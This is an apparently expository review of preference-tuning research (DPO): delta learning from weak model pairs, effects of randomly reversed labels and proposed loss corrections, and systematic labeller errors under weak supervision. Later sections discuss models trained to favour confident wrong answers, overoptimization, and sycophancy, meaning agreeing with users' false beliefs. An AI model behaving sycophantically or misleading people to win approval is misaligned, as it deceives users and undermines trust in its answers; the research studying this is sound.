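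Geng and colleagues show that E is usually small if the teachers' errors are random and d is large. In the example, at least 90% of randomly drawn teachers with these accuracies would help the student once d exceeds about 617. Language models have far more parameters than that, but their errors aren't random. They learn from much of the same text and, when used as judges, often make the same mistakes. The theorem shows that weak teachers can help a stronger student, but it doesn't show that real ones usually will.

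The gain also depends on stopping training early enough. If all the errors in the example are unrelated, the student's accuracy rises from 70.5% to at most 70.8%. With further training it falls, eventually approaching 54.6%, because the student's weights come to consist almost entirely of the difference between its teachers. DPO limits this kind of drift by penalizing movement away from the starting model, but the loss in the theorem has no such penalty.

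### Evidence that good answers matter more

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 17 open models and had a large language model score them from 0 to 9. They built sets of pairs with similar score gaps between the two answers but different levels of quality, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each set. The model trained on preferred answers that scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better on average than the one trained on preferred answers that scored 6 or less. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat requests, the difference was 17.1 points.

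They also found that a gap can be too wide. Gaps of 2 or 3 points gave results 5.42 points better than gaps of 4 or more, and 1.29 points better than gaps of 1 point. They think very wide gaps make the comparison too easy for the model to learn much from it.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about quality. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, used a reward model to rank five answers to each, and trained the same Tülu model on different combinations of those answers. The averages below are unweighted means of their five benchmark scores.

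| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 54.5 |
| Low | Worst | 59.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 60.2 |
| High | Worst | 62.5 |
| Best | Worst | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 62.0 |

Replacing low-quality preferred answers with the best ones added 4.4 points. That change also widened the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better preferred answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers stayed the same.

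The table also supports Geng and colleagues. Preferring a low-quality answer to the worst one produced more than half of the largest gain. But on a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations, preferring low-quality answers to the worst lowered the average from 54.5 to 53.5, while preferring the best answers raised it to 56.6.

### What could explain the conflict

All three teams trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the starting model can't explain the difference in their results. The range of quality probably explains part of it. In Geng and colleagues' comparison with the original Tülu data, the preferred answers differed by about half a point on a five-point scale, whereas He and colleagues compared answers scoring at least 8 on a ten-point scale with answers scoring 6 or less. When He and colleagues also required high scores in data they had already improved in other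 ways, the average rose by only 1.4 points.

Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the preferred answers were far below the model's level. But they saw little further benefit once the preferred answers had reached Tülu's level, while the other teams' results kept improving with quality. A low score in the other teams' studies doesn't mean that an answer was worse than what Tülu would have written, so the teams may have measured different ranges of the same relationship between answer quality and gains.

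The benchmarks differ too. Pan and colleagues' differences of 7.1 to 8.7 points are for chat answers judged by a language model. On exam questions, instruction following and arithmetic, the same changes in quality made a difference of 0.7 to 3.1 points. Only one of Geng and colleagues' eleven benchmarks used a language model as judge. The choice of benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tülu scored higher on that one after training on the weak Qwen pairs (36.1) than after training on the original data (32.8).

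### Where the rejected answers come from

Pan and colleagues also argue from theory that good preferred answers are important. They show that perfect DPO training multiplies each answer's starting probability by (π_w/π_l)^(1/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1, where π_w and π_l are the answer's shares among the preferred and the rejected answers. They conclude that it would be unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than its preferred answers.

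Under the formula, preferred answers that are worse than the model's own can still improve it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, the source of the preferred answers is right 30% of the time, the source of the rejected answers 10% of the time, and β = 1. Training multiplies the probability of the correct answer by 0.3/0.1 = 3 and that of the wrong one by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. After rescaling, the model is right 79% of the time, far more often than either source.

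If the rejected answers come from the model itself, the multipliers become 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for correct answers and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for wrong ones, and the model's accuracy falls to 30%, the same as that of the preferred answers. Weak preferred answers can help when the rejected ones are even weaker, but do harm when the rejected ones are the model's own better attempts. A smaller β would strengthen both effects.

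An experiment by Pan and colleagues fits the second case. They kept a fixed set of good preferred answers and drew the rejected ones from the model as it trained. The results were almost the same as with SFT on the preferred answers, with AlpacaEval 2 scores of 37.6 and 35.8. If DPO behaves like SFT under these conditions, weak preferred answers should make the model worse, as they do in SFT.

Another of their theorems implies that DPO can't change the probability of a good answer that never appears in the pairs. The theorem leaves out the side effects of shared parameters, and delta learning depends on those effects.

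When the two sides of every pair come from different sources, the model can also learn to tell the sources apart rather than what makes an answer good. He and colleagues saw this risk when they took all the preferred answers from other models and all the rejected ones from Tülu itself. The trained model averaged 15.9 over three benchmarks, slightly below the untrained model's 16.9 and well below the 29.4 reached when both sides contained a mixture of sources. Swapping the sources, so that all the preferred answers came from Tülu, gave 23.4.

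Huang and Goyal found a similar problem with their rule of always preferring Gemma's answer to Mistral's. Of their three ways of making pairs, this one gave the worst results, and on several tests the models did worse than before training. Llama-3.2-1B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell from 14.2 to 10.3, but rose to 20.0 when a reward model labelled the same pairs individually. The trained model picked up habits that distinguished Gemma's answers from Mistral's, such as using more emojis. Geng and colleagues paired models from a single family, which probably kept differences in style smaller and may be why their equally crude rule worked.

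### What Olmo 3 took from the idea

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later family of open models from the same institute, has a section called "Preference Tuning with Delta Learning". The models' developers first tried to improve OLMo 2's preference data by collecting answers from better models, but this brought no gain. They then built pairs with the gap in quality between the two answers in mind and had GPT judge the answers. These pairs did significantly better than the old ones. According to the slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, the developers deliberately included weak models in the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

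They also labelled pairs by model size. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a team member explains that for the reasoning models, they marked answers from Qwen3-32B as preferred over those from Qwen3-0.6B. The two kinds of data improved different skills, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The institute, Ai2, later applied the recipe for its 7B instruction-following model to a 32B version.

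So the developers kept the wide gap between preferred and rejected answers, but took the preferred answers from a strong model, Qwen3-32B. Their result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn from answers worse than its own. It may still fit the first condition of the hypothesis, which concerns the effect of SFT. *OLMo 3 Think*, a set of notes on the report, says that further SFT on the preferred answers could hurt the model, while DPO on the pairs improved it.

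The method also had side effects. Preferred answers tended to be longer than rejected ones, and in a fifth of the unfiltered pairs labelled by size, the difference was at least 564 tokens. The best amount of data depended on the task, so adding pairs could still improve one skill when a different skill had already begun to decline. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which tested pairs from the same two Qwen3 models, reports that a habit of agreeing with the user can pass to the trained model even when the data are neutral.

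A wide gap may also do little for very small models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested several datasets on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, whose average over seven benchmarks was 40.2. Pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised that average by 0.2 points, and pairs from a 32B and a 1B OLMo 2 model raised it by 1.3. The preference mix made for the 1B OLMo 2 model raised the average by 3.2.

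## What happens when some labels are reversed at random?

Reversing labels at random weakens what a model learns from preference pairs, but the model still learns in the right direction if fewer than half of the labels are reversed. The harm varies widely between experiments and often rises steeply as the noise rate, η, approaches 0.5. Researchers have proposed several corrections, each of which requires information beyond the labels themselves.

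### How reversal shrinks a preference

Suppose a careful labeller would prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and chance then reverses each label with probability η, whatever the answers contain. The recorded label favours A if the careful label favoured A and survived, or if it favoured B and chance reversed it. The probability of one or the other is

(1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = η + (1 − 2η)P

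With P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is log(P/(1 − P)), so the gap implied by the labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The gap stays positive, so a model that fits the labels still ranks A above B. Liang and colleagues prove that the best-fitting DPO model follows the same formula.

Wide score gaps shrink the most. At η = 0.2, the gap for a 60% preference shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24, while the gap for a 99% preference shrinks from 4.60 to 1.35. Even if A should always win, the labels imply a gap of only log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. As a result, a single scale of scores may no longer fit the labels. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead of C by 4.39, the sum of the two gaps. After reversal, the labels imply gaps of 1.05 between A and B, 1.05 between B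 and C, and 1.34 between A and C, which is less than the sum of the first two.

Smaller gaps also weaken training. In the exact solution behind DPO, halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this when they reversed 10% or 30% of the labels in a dataset of film reviews. Over the same amount of training, the model moved away from its reference more slowly and performed worse.

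### Why more pairs help and more passes can hurt

Suppose A is right and B is wrong. At a noise rate of η = 0.2, a single label is right 80% of the time, and the majority of nine independent labels is right 98% of the time. At η = 0.4, the majority of nine is right only 73% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 100 labels. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 at η = 0.2, 25 at η = 0.4 and 100 at η = 0.45. At η = 0.5, no number of labels is enough, because each label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

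Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a reversed label can only be outweighed by correct labels on other pairs that teach the same thing. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses when this works. In the paper's model, prompts fall into two groups that call for opposite one-word answers, and training has to find the boundary between them in the language model's internal representation. If the groups are compact and far apart, a reversed label barely moves the boundary, because the correctly labelled examples near it outweigh it.

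Im and Li prove that the error rate on new pairs then stays close to zero until the noise rate comes within a certain margin of 0.5. The margin is proportional to √(log N/N), where N is the number of pairs, so it shrinks nearly eightfold as N grows from 1,000 to 100,000. If the groups are less distinct, N must grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2η)² (ignoring logarithmic factors), the same factor as in the majority vote.

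In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of statements about a model's attitudes, accuracy held up to a higher noise rate on the set whose two groups of statements were further apart in the model's representation. The groups were 18.3 units apart for statements about acausal trade, a speculative form of cooperation between agents that can't communicate, and 5.1 units apart for statements about removing safety precautions. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated the groups less clearly in both sets and was less robust to noise on both.

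The theorem covers only the early part of training, before the loss has fallen far. With more training, a large model can learn the labels of individual pairs. If each pair has only one label, the loss can approach zero only when the model ranks every pair as labelled, including those with reversed labels. DPO speeds up the learning of reversed labels by giving the most weight to pairs whose labels conflict with what the model has learned.

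Liang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, varying the number of passes through the data, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the reference one. With no labels reversed, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 49.0% after one pass to 53.6% after two. With 20% reversed, it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three. Mistral-7B's fell from 56.8% to 48.6% in the same conditions.

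### How much performance falls

In an early study published in April 2024, Gao and colleagues treated the rankings of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, generated labels with known noise rates, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those of the model before DPO.

Below a noise rate of 0.3, each increase of 0.1 lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 0.4, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half of the comparisons at a noise rate of 0.45, but fewer than half at 0.5. The majority-vote calculation probably explains why the win rate fell faster at higher noise rates. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 roughly doubles the number of labels needed, which a large dataset can still supply, while going from 0.4 to 0.45 quadruples a number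 that is already high.

Also in 2024, Wu and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's human preferences. They measured preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which DPO raised the preferred answer's probability more than the rejected answer's. Accuracy fell from 63.63% with no added reversals to 61.28% with 20% of labels reversed and 55.23% with 40%. Guessing gives 50%, so reversing 40% of labels cut the model's lead over guessing from 13.63 percentage points to 5.23.

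The real effect may be larger, because these data contained errors before anyone added more. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25% to 30%. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, reversing 40% of all labels at random makes 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 45% wrong, since some reversals correct existing errors. The experiment then compares error rates of 25% and 45%. The held-out labels have the same error rate as the original data, so a model with a true accuracy of 77% would score 63.6%, and one with 60% would score 55.2%. On these assumptions, the true fall is twice the reported one. This estimate is rough because some of the 25% may reflect differences in taste.

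In another early study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained four kinds of reward model on four datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant". These percentages make the models look more robust than they are. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would keep 71% of it, and a model that keeps 78.9% is right only 55% of the time.

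Shen and colleagues also found that the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies. Accuracy changes little at first, because it depends only on which answer has the higher score. On UltraFeedback, reversing 30% of labels brought the predicted probabilities closer to how often the models were right, cutting the average mismatch from 0.183 to 0.086. The original models had probably been overconfident, and the reversed labels made them less so.

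### Making the model less certain

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from reversed labels by raising β and by increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Neither worked in general, and more dropout made the results significantly worse. Other corrections change the loss instead.

These are easier to compare using p, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. In DPO, p = σ(u), where u is the number inside σ in its loss. The ordinary loss is −log p, and each pair's weight in training is 1 − p.

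Label smoothing assumes that every label has a small chance of being wrong. The loss becomes 1 − s times the ordinary loss plus s times the loss for the opposite label. The weight becomes 1 − p − s, which reaches zero when p = 1 − s. With s = 0.2, training stops widening the gap once p reaches 0.8, so the model can't become certain of a reversed label.

But smoothing doesn't undo the shrinkage caused by reversal. With unlimited data, it shrinks the preference further, from 0.74 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.64. Liang and colleagues show that reversed labels leave the solution unchanged only if s = 0.5, at which the model learns nothing. In Wu and colleagues' test, smoothing gave 55.31% at 40% reversal, almost the same as plain DPO.

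### Subtracting the expected mistakes

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, aims to recover the original preference. Let L(w,l) be the ordinary loss for a pair as labelled, and L(l,w) the loss with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The corrected loss is

[(1 − η)L(w,l) − ηL(l,w)] / (1 − 2η)

At η = 0.2, this is 1.33 L(w,l) − 0.33 L(l,w). Suppose A is the better answer. The correction works in three steps:

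1. In 80% of cases the label is correct, and the loss is 1.33 L(A,B) − 0.33 L(B,A).
2. In the other 20% the label is reversed, and the loss is 1.33 L(B,A) − 0.33 L(A,B).
3. In the average, L(A,B) is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and L(B,A) by 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.

What remains is L(A,B), the loss for the clean label. The correction is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

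The corrected loss can still be far off for a particular dataset. At η = 0.4, the multipliers are 3 and −2, so chance differences in which labels were reversed have a large effect. The loss for a single pair has no lower limit, because the subtracted term L(l,w) grows indefinitely as the model becomes more certain. The pair's weight is 1 − p + η/(1 − 2η), which never drops below 0.33 at η = 0.2, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart even after the model has learned the label. If that label is reversed and no similar pair counteracts it, training pushes them in the wrong direction.

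Developers must also know η. In effect, the correction solves the reversal formula for P, giving P = (observed probability − η)/(1 − 2η). If the true η is 0.2 and the observed probability is 0.74, P is 0.9. Assuming η = 0.1 would give 0.8 instead. Assuming η = 0.3 would give 1.1, which is impossible for a probability, and the loss would then keep falling however wide the gap became.

A preference of 90% with a fifth of the labels reversed at random produces the same data as a preference of 74% with none reversed. A developer can't distinguish the two from the labels alone and needs outside information, such as a sample of pairs checked against known answers.

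### Giving suspect pairs less weight

Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, doesn't require η. It multiplies each pair's weight by p raised to the power 1/β′, where β′ is a setting separate from β, and rescales the multipliers so that they average 1. This gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns a lower probability.

Their example has two pairs, the second with a reversed label. The model gives the recorded labels probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.37. With β′ = 1, the default, the multipliers are 1.42 and 0.58. With β′ = 0.1, they are almost exactly 2 and 0, so the second pair has almost no effect.

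Dr. DPO raised preference accuracy from 55.23% to 58.83% when 40% of labels were reversed, and from 63.63% to 66.22% with no added reversals. Wu and colleagues take the second gain as a sign that the original data contained errors. Dr. DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers was 56.67% with no added reversals and 61.65% with 40% reversed. More wrong labels shouldn't help, so chance may account for several percentage points in these comparisons.

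*ROPO*, the paper by Liang and colleagues, adds a second term, 1 − p, to the ordinary loss and in the main experiments gives it 14 times the weight. This term can't exceed 1, whereas −log p grows without limit, so a single reversed pair has less influence. If the label is reversed with probability η, the average of the new term is

(1 − η)(1 − p) + ηp = η + (1 − 2η)(1 − p)

where p is now the model's probability for the correct label. Reversal shifts and rescales the term but doesn't move its minimum, provided η is below 0.5. The developer therefore doesn't need to know η, but the strength of the preference is lost. If 60% of people prefer one of two poems, the term pushes the model towards certainty. Keeping some of the ordinary loss softens this.

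Between rounds of training, ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then samples new answers to the same prompts and adds pairs that mark an original answer as preferred to a new one. In a test with 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, DPO won 82.7% of comparisons. The new loss raised this to 86.3%, dropping pairs raised it further to 88.1%, and adding new pairs lowered it to 87.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the new loss, although Liang and colleagues describe dropping pairs as the most effective part.

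### Predicting the reversed label

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds the reversal formula into the loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, replace −log p with

−log(p + a(1 − p)), where a = η/(1 − η)

Multiplying the part in brackets by 1 − η gives (1 − η)p + η(1 − p), the probability of the recorded label after random reversal. Training therefore compares the recorded labels with the model's preferences as they would appear after reversal, so the preferences themselves need not reflect the reversals. The same idea works for reward models.

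At η = 0.2, a is 0.25, and the loss for a pair can't exceed −log 0.25 = 1.39. If the model strongly disagrees with the label, with u = −5, the pair's weight is 0.02, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO.

Wang and colleagues prove that their method, UDPO, still has the right solution if the developer assumes too high a noise rate. This is an advantage over robust DPO, but the proof assumes that the better answer should always win. Suppose A should win only 90% of the time and random reversal lowers this to 74%. Assuming η = 0.3 then makes the model certain of A, because even a model that is certain of A would predict that only 70% of the labels favour it, which is still below 74%. Overestimating η is therefore safer for arithmetic, where one answer is correct, than for poems, where preferences can reasonably differ.

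They compared several methods on Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-5 chose between each trained model's answers and those of the model before preference training. Each cell below gives the win rates with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels reversed.

| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4%, 80.4%, 69.8% | 72.2%, 64.6%, 56.1% |
| Label smoothing | 85.3%, 80.2%, 70.9% | 69.6%, 61.0%, 57.0% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0%, 89.3%, 84.4% | 85.9%, 83.5%, 77.3% |
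| Dr. DPO | 88.2%, 88.2%, 81.6% | 86.8%, 84.3%, 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8%, 90.4%, 85.6% | 86.3%, 85.3%, 77.2% |

UDPO did best on dialogue, but Dr. DPO was well ahead on summaries when 40% of the labels were reversed. Robust DPO also did much better than in the 2024 tests, where it scored 57.11% on Wu and colleagues' measure with 40% reversed. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each rival method, which a developer can do only with a reliable way to compare the results. On summaries, three of the corrections beat DPO by about 14 points even with no labels reversed. Errors already in the data may explain this, or the new losses may suit the training settings better.

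### When the chance of reversal depends on the answers

All the losses so far use the same setting for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a separate chance of reversal, ε, for each pair. Its method, FA-DPO, uses the loss −log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)). If ε were the same for every pair, this loss would differ from UDPO's only by a constant.

FA-DPO predicts ε, the probability that a pair's label was reversed, from the lengths of the answers, the probabilities the model assigns to them, and how much training has changed those probabilities. It alternates between improving this prediction and training the language model. If ε is 0.5, the pair has no effect on training, and if it is higher, training favours the answer that the labeller rejected.

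To test it, Xu and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs that scored highest on a formula based on the same features. With 40% of the labels reversed this way, Pythia-1B's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 51.9% with DPO, 47.7% with robust DPO and 70.8% with FA-DPO. On a second dataset with much clearer differences between answers, DPO's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 58.6%, while FA-DPO's stayed at 98.8%.

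The test conditions favoured FA-DPO because it estimated the reversals with the same kind of formula that had produced them. Xu and colleagues made the test harder by letting FA-DPO use only the answers' lengths, but real labellers' mistakes may not follow that kind of formula.

The features also stay the same if the two answers swap places. FA-DPO can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when the answers differ greatly in length, but it cannot directly learn that the labeller favours the longer one. The theorem on learning ε assumes that the language model already predicts the clean preferences accurately.

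| Correction | What the developer must choose or know | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | How much doubt to add | The same doubt suits every pair |
| Robust DPO | The exact noise rate | Every label has the same chance of reversal |
| Dr. DPO | How sharply to reduce weights | The model tends to find reversed labels unlikely |
| ROPO | The weight of the new term and the share of pairs to drop | Reversed labels are a minority and have high losses |
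| UDPO | An upper limit on the noise rate | The better answer should always win |
| FA-DPO | Features that might predict reversal | The model and features can reveal which labels are wrong |

### Why artificial reversals may understate the harm

Artificial reversals are usually random errors, which tend to cancel as the dataset grows. Real labellers also make systematic errors, and adding more data doesn't cancel these. A model that has learned a systematic error assigns a low probability to the correct labels, so Dr. DPO and ROPO would give those labels less weight.

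Mistakes that depend on the answers' features may do more harm than random ones. When Xu and colleagues reversed 30% of UltraFeedback's labels according to such features, DPO's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 55.4%, or 81% of its original level. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the same dataset's labels at random, their reward models kept at least 93% of their original accuracy. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and training methods, and Xu and colleagues removed the closest pairs before reversing any labels.

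Gao and colleagues reversed some labels at random, and also simulated labellers who made more mistakes when two answers were close in quality. Both kinds of error did similar harm at the same noise rate. This is some evidence that the harm doesn't depend on the kind of error, but none of the simulated labellers consistently favoured a feature such as length or a confident tone.

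## What happens when the labeller keeps making the same mistake?

If a labeller regularly chooses false answers because they sound confident or agree with the user, training makes the model more confident or more agreeable, and more such labels strengthen the effect. In the most direct test, DPO brought little or no improvement when a small model labelled a larger model's answers, and perfect labels restored the gain. Human labellers make systematic errors too, but the best-known evidence that training on human approval makes models more misleading is disputed.

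### Errors that follow a rule

In the earlier example of 1,000 arithmetic pairs, the labeller is wrong only on the 200 where the wrong answer sounds more confident. If both answers sound equally confident in the other 800, a reward model can reproduce every label by giving 3 points for confidence and 2 for correctness. If the 200 errors were random, even the best reward model would match only about 80% of new labels from the same labeller, which would alert the developer to a problem. When the errors follow confidence, the model can match all of the new labels, although a fifth of them are wrong.

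Asking more people doesn't help if they tend to make the same mistake. If 60% of labellers fall for a confident wrong answer, adding more labellers makes a majority vote more likely to choose it.

Suppose a model's answers to a hard question are correct but hesitant 25% of the time, wrong and hesitant 50% of the time, and wrong and confident 25% of the time. With β = 1 and the scores above, the exact solution behind DPO raises confident wrong answers to 68% and leaves correct answers at 25%. Without the reward model's bonus for confidence, correct answers would rise to 71%, so the bonus cancels the whole improvement.

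### A small model as the labeller

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used small models to supervise larger ones because they wanted labellers whose mistakes came from faulty reasoning rather than chance. The tasks were school arithmetic from GSM8K, database queries from BIRD, and SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe requests that a model should refuse.

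For each task, they trained two copies of a small model using correct answers to half of the training questions. The first copy learned to write answers. The second learned to compare answers by picking correct ones over worse ones that the first copy had produced during training. The first copy then answered the other half of the questions, and they trained a larger model on those flawed answers with SFT.

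Several rounds of DPO followed. In each round, the larger model wrote six answers per question, which Ye and colleagues arranged into three pairs. The small comparer labelled the pairs, and they kept the 15% of labels with the highest confidence. A 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and SaferPaca, and a 70-billion-parameter model on database queries. In a fourth setting, the 7-billion-parameter model supervised the 70-billion-parameter model on arithmetic.

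SFT worked fairly well. The larger model always did better than the small model that had written its training answers, though much worse than it did after SFT on correct answers. It could still have improved a lot, but DPO helped little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. In the smaller arithmetic setting, accuracy was 35.9% after the first round of DPO and 34.1% after the fourth. When the researchers used all the comparer's labels instead of the most confident 15%, accuracy after one round was 32%.

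To test whether the labels caused DPO's failure, they replaced the comparer with an answer key that always picked the better answer. DPO then improved the model, whether SFT had used the full flawed set of answers or only the correct ones in it, so SFT on flawed data alone can't explain the failure. They ran this test only on arithmetic.

### One setting for good and bad labels

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimization, in which further training fits the labels better but makes the answers worse. A developer can limit this by raising β, the setting that holds the model near its starting point. But β applies to every pair, whether its label is right or wrong.

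A simple calculation illustrates the conflict. Suppose half of the questions are plain and half contain a trap that makes one wrong answer persuasive. Before training, the model answers 30% of plain questions correctly, and 80% of the labels on those questions favour the right answer. It answers 70% of trap questions correctly, but 60% of the labels on those favour the wrong answer. If each question has two possible answers, perfect DPO training multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4^(1/β) on plain questions and by (2/3)^(1/β) on trap questions.

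| β | Right on plain questions | Right on trap questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 38% | 68% |
| 0.03 | about 100% | about 0% | 50% |

A high β preserves the model's correct answers to trap questions but leaves most of its mistakes on plain questions uncorrected. Lowering β corrects those mistakes but makes the model get the trap questions wrong. If 80% of labels favoured the right answer on both kinds of question, lowering β would keep improving the model's answers.

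Ye and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GSM8K. Lower values of β gave better results with perfect labels, but with the small model's labels, low values made the larger model worse and only a narrow range of fairly high values helped. But high values also prevented the large changes needed to undo the mistakes the model had copied during SFT.

Losses designed for randomly reversed labels didn't solve the problem. In the smaller arithmetic setting, Ye and colleagues tried label smoothing, robust DPO and IPO (another variant of DPO).

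| Method | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| Label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

Robust DPO assumes one noise rate for all labels, but no single rate fits a labeller who is usually right on plain questions and usually wrong on trap questions.

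### Using comparisons to repair the training answers

The last row of the table is the alternative that Ye and colleagues propose. Iterative label refinement uses comparisons to decide which answers belong in the SFT data. "Label" in its name means a training answer, not the mark on a preference pair. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the SFT data into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
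3. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it hasn't seen.
4. Ask the labeller to compare each new answer with the existing one.
5. Replace the existing answer if the labeller prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round.

The developer then trains a new model on the repaired data. The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in the answers it was trained on, but its answers to unseen questions are often better than the existing ones.

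Suppose 30% of the existing answers and 35% of the new ones are correct, independently of each other, and when exactly one answer in a pair is correct, the labeller picks it 70% of the time. Without the limit, a correct answer would replace a wrong one on 17.2% of the questions, and a wrong answer would replace a correct one on 5.9%. The share of correct answers in the dataset would rise from 30% to about 41%, even though the labeller chooses wrongly in 30% of those pairs.

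The method beat DPO in all four settings, but the differences were modest, at about eight points or less. In the smaller arithmetic setting, accuracy peaked at 38.5% in the third round and then fell to 37.9%.

The advantage probably depends more on how the developer uses a comparison than on the kind of comparison. Ye and colleagues also had the labeller compare new answers with existing ones and used these comparisons for DPO, but accuracy still fell from 36.3% to 34.8% over four rounds. In label refinement, a mistaken comparison can put one wrong answer into the data, but the next model starts afresh. In DPO, the same mistake pushes the model further in the wrong direction, and later rounds build on the result.

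Label refinement still needs the labeller's comparisons. When the researchers replaced answers without asking the labeller, performance fell on every task, although the new answers should have been somewhat better on average. They suggest that the model may have deteriorated from training on its own unselected output. Refinement also doesn't remove systematic error, because if the labeller finds a certain kind of mistake persuasive, answers containing it can still enter the dataset and stay there.

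### People in a hurry

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with online workers and a 70-billion-parameter model. The workers wrote 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and had 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker later replaced this with the model's answer, which correctly described the machine-learning method.

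Label refinement again did better than DPO, but DPO still improved the model. With a low β the model improved quickly and then levelled off, and with a high β it improved slowly. The researchers note that this looks more like their experiments with flawed training answers and reliable comparisons. The workers could apparently compare answers to everyday instructions well in under a minute. So the evidence that DPO fails comes from the experiments with small models, and the workers' results show only that label refinement can also beat DPO when the comparisons are fairly good.

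### Why weak writers helped and a weak labeller didn't

DPO did work on pairs of answers from a weak model and a smaller, even weaker one, although always marking the larger model's answer as preferred got perhaps a fifth of the labels backwards. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results, but neither team tested them.

The outcome most likely depends on which mistakes the labeller and the trained model share. Ye and colleagues trained a larger model to imitate a small one, and their labeller was a copy of the same small model with different training. The labeller was therefore probably inclined to accept the mistakes that the larger model had picked up. In the theory of delta learning, this kind of overlap can make the trained model worse. When the larger model's answer is always labelled as preferred, errors of judgement can't affect the label because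 no labeller judges the answers.

The answers also came from different models. Ye and colleagues took both answers in a pair from the model in training, so the answers in many pairs were probably close in quality. They also collected new answers in every round. If one round made a persuasive mistake more common, the mistake appeared in more pairs in the next round, and the labeller had more chances to reward it. A fixed set of pairs from two other models doesn't have this feedback loop.

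Using Ye and colleagues' small comparer to relabel the pairs from the weak and weaker models could separate these explanations. If DPO then failed, the labeller would be the likely cause. If it still worked, the source of the answers would matter more.

### Answers that agree with the user

People can have systematic preferences even when they aren't in a hurry. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's false belief. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these features.

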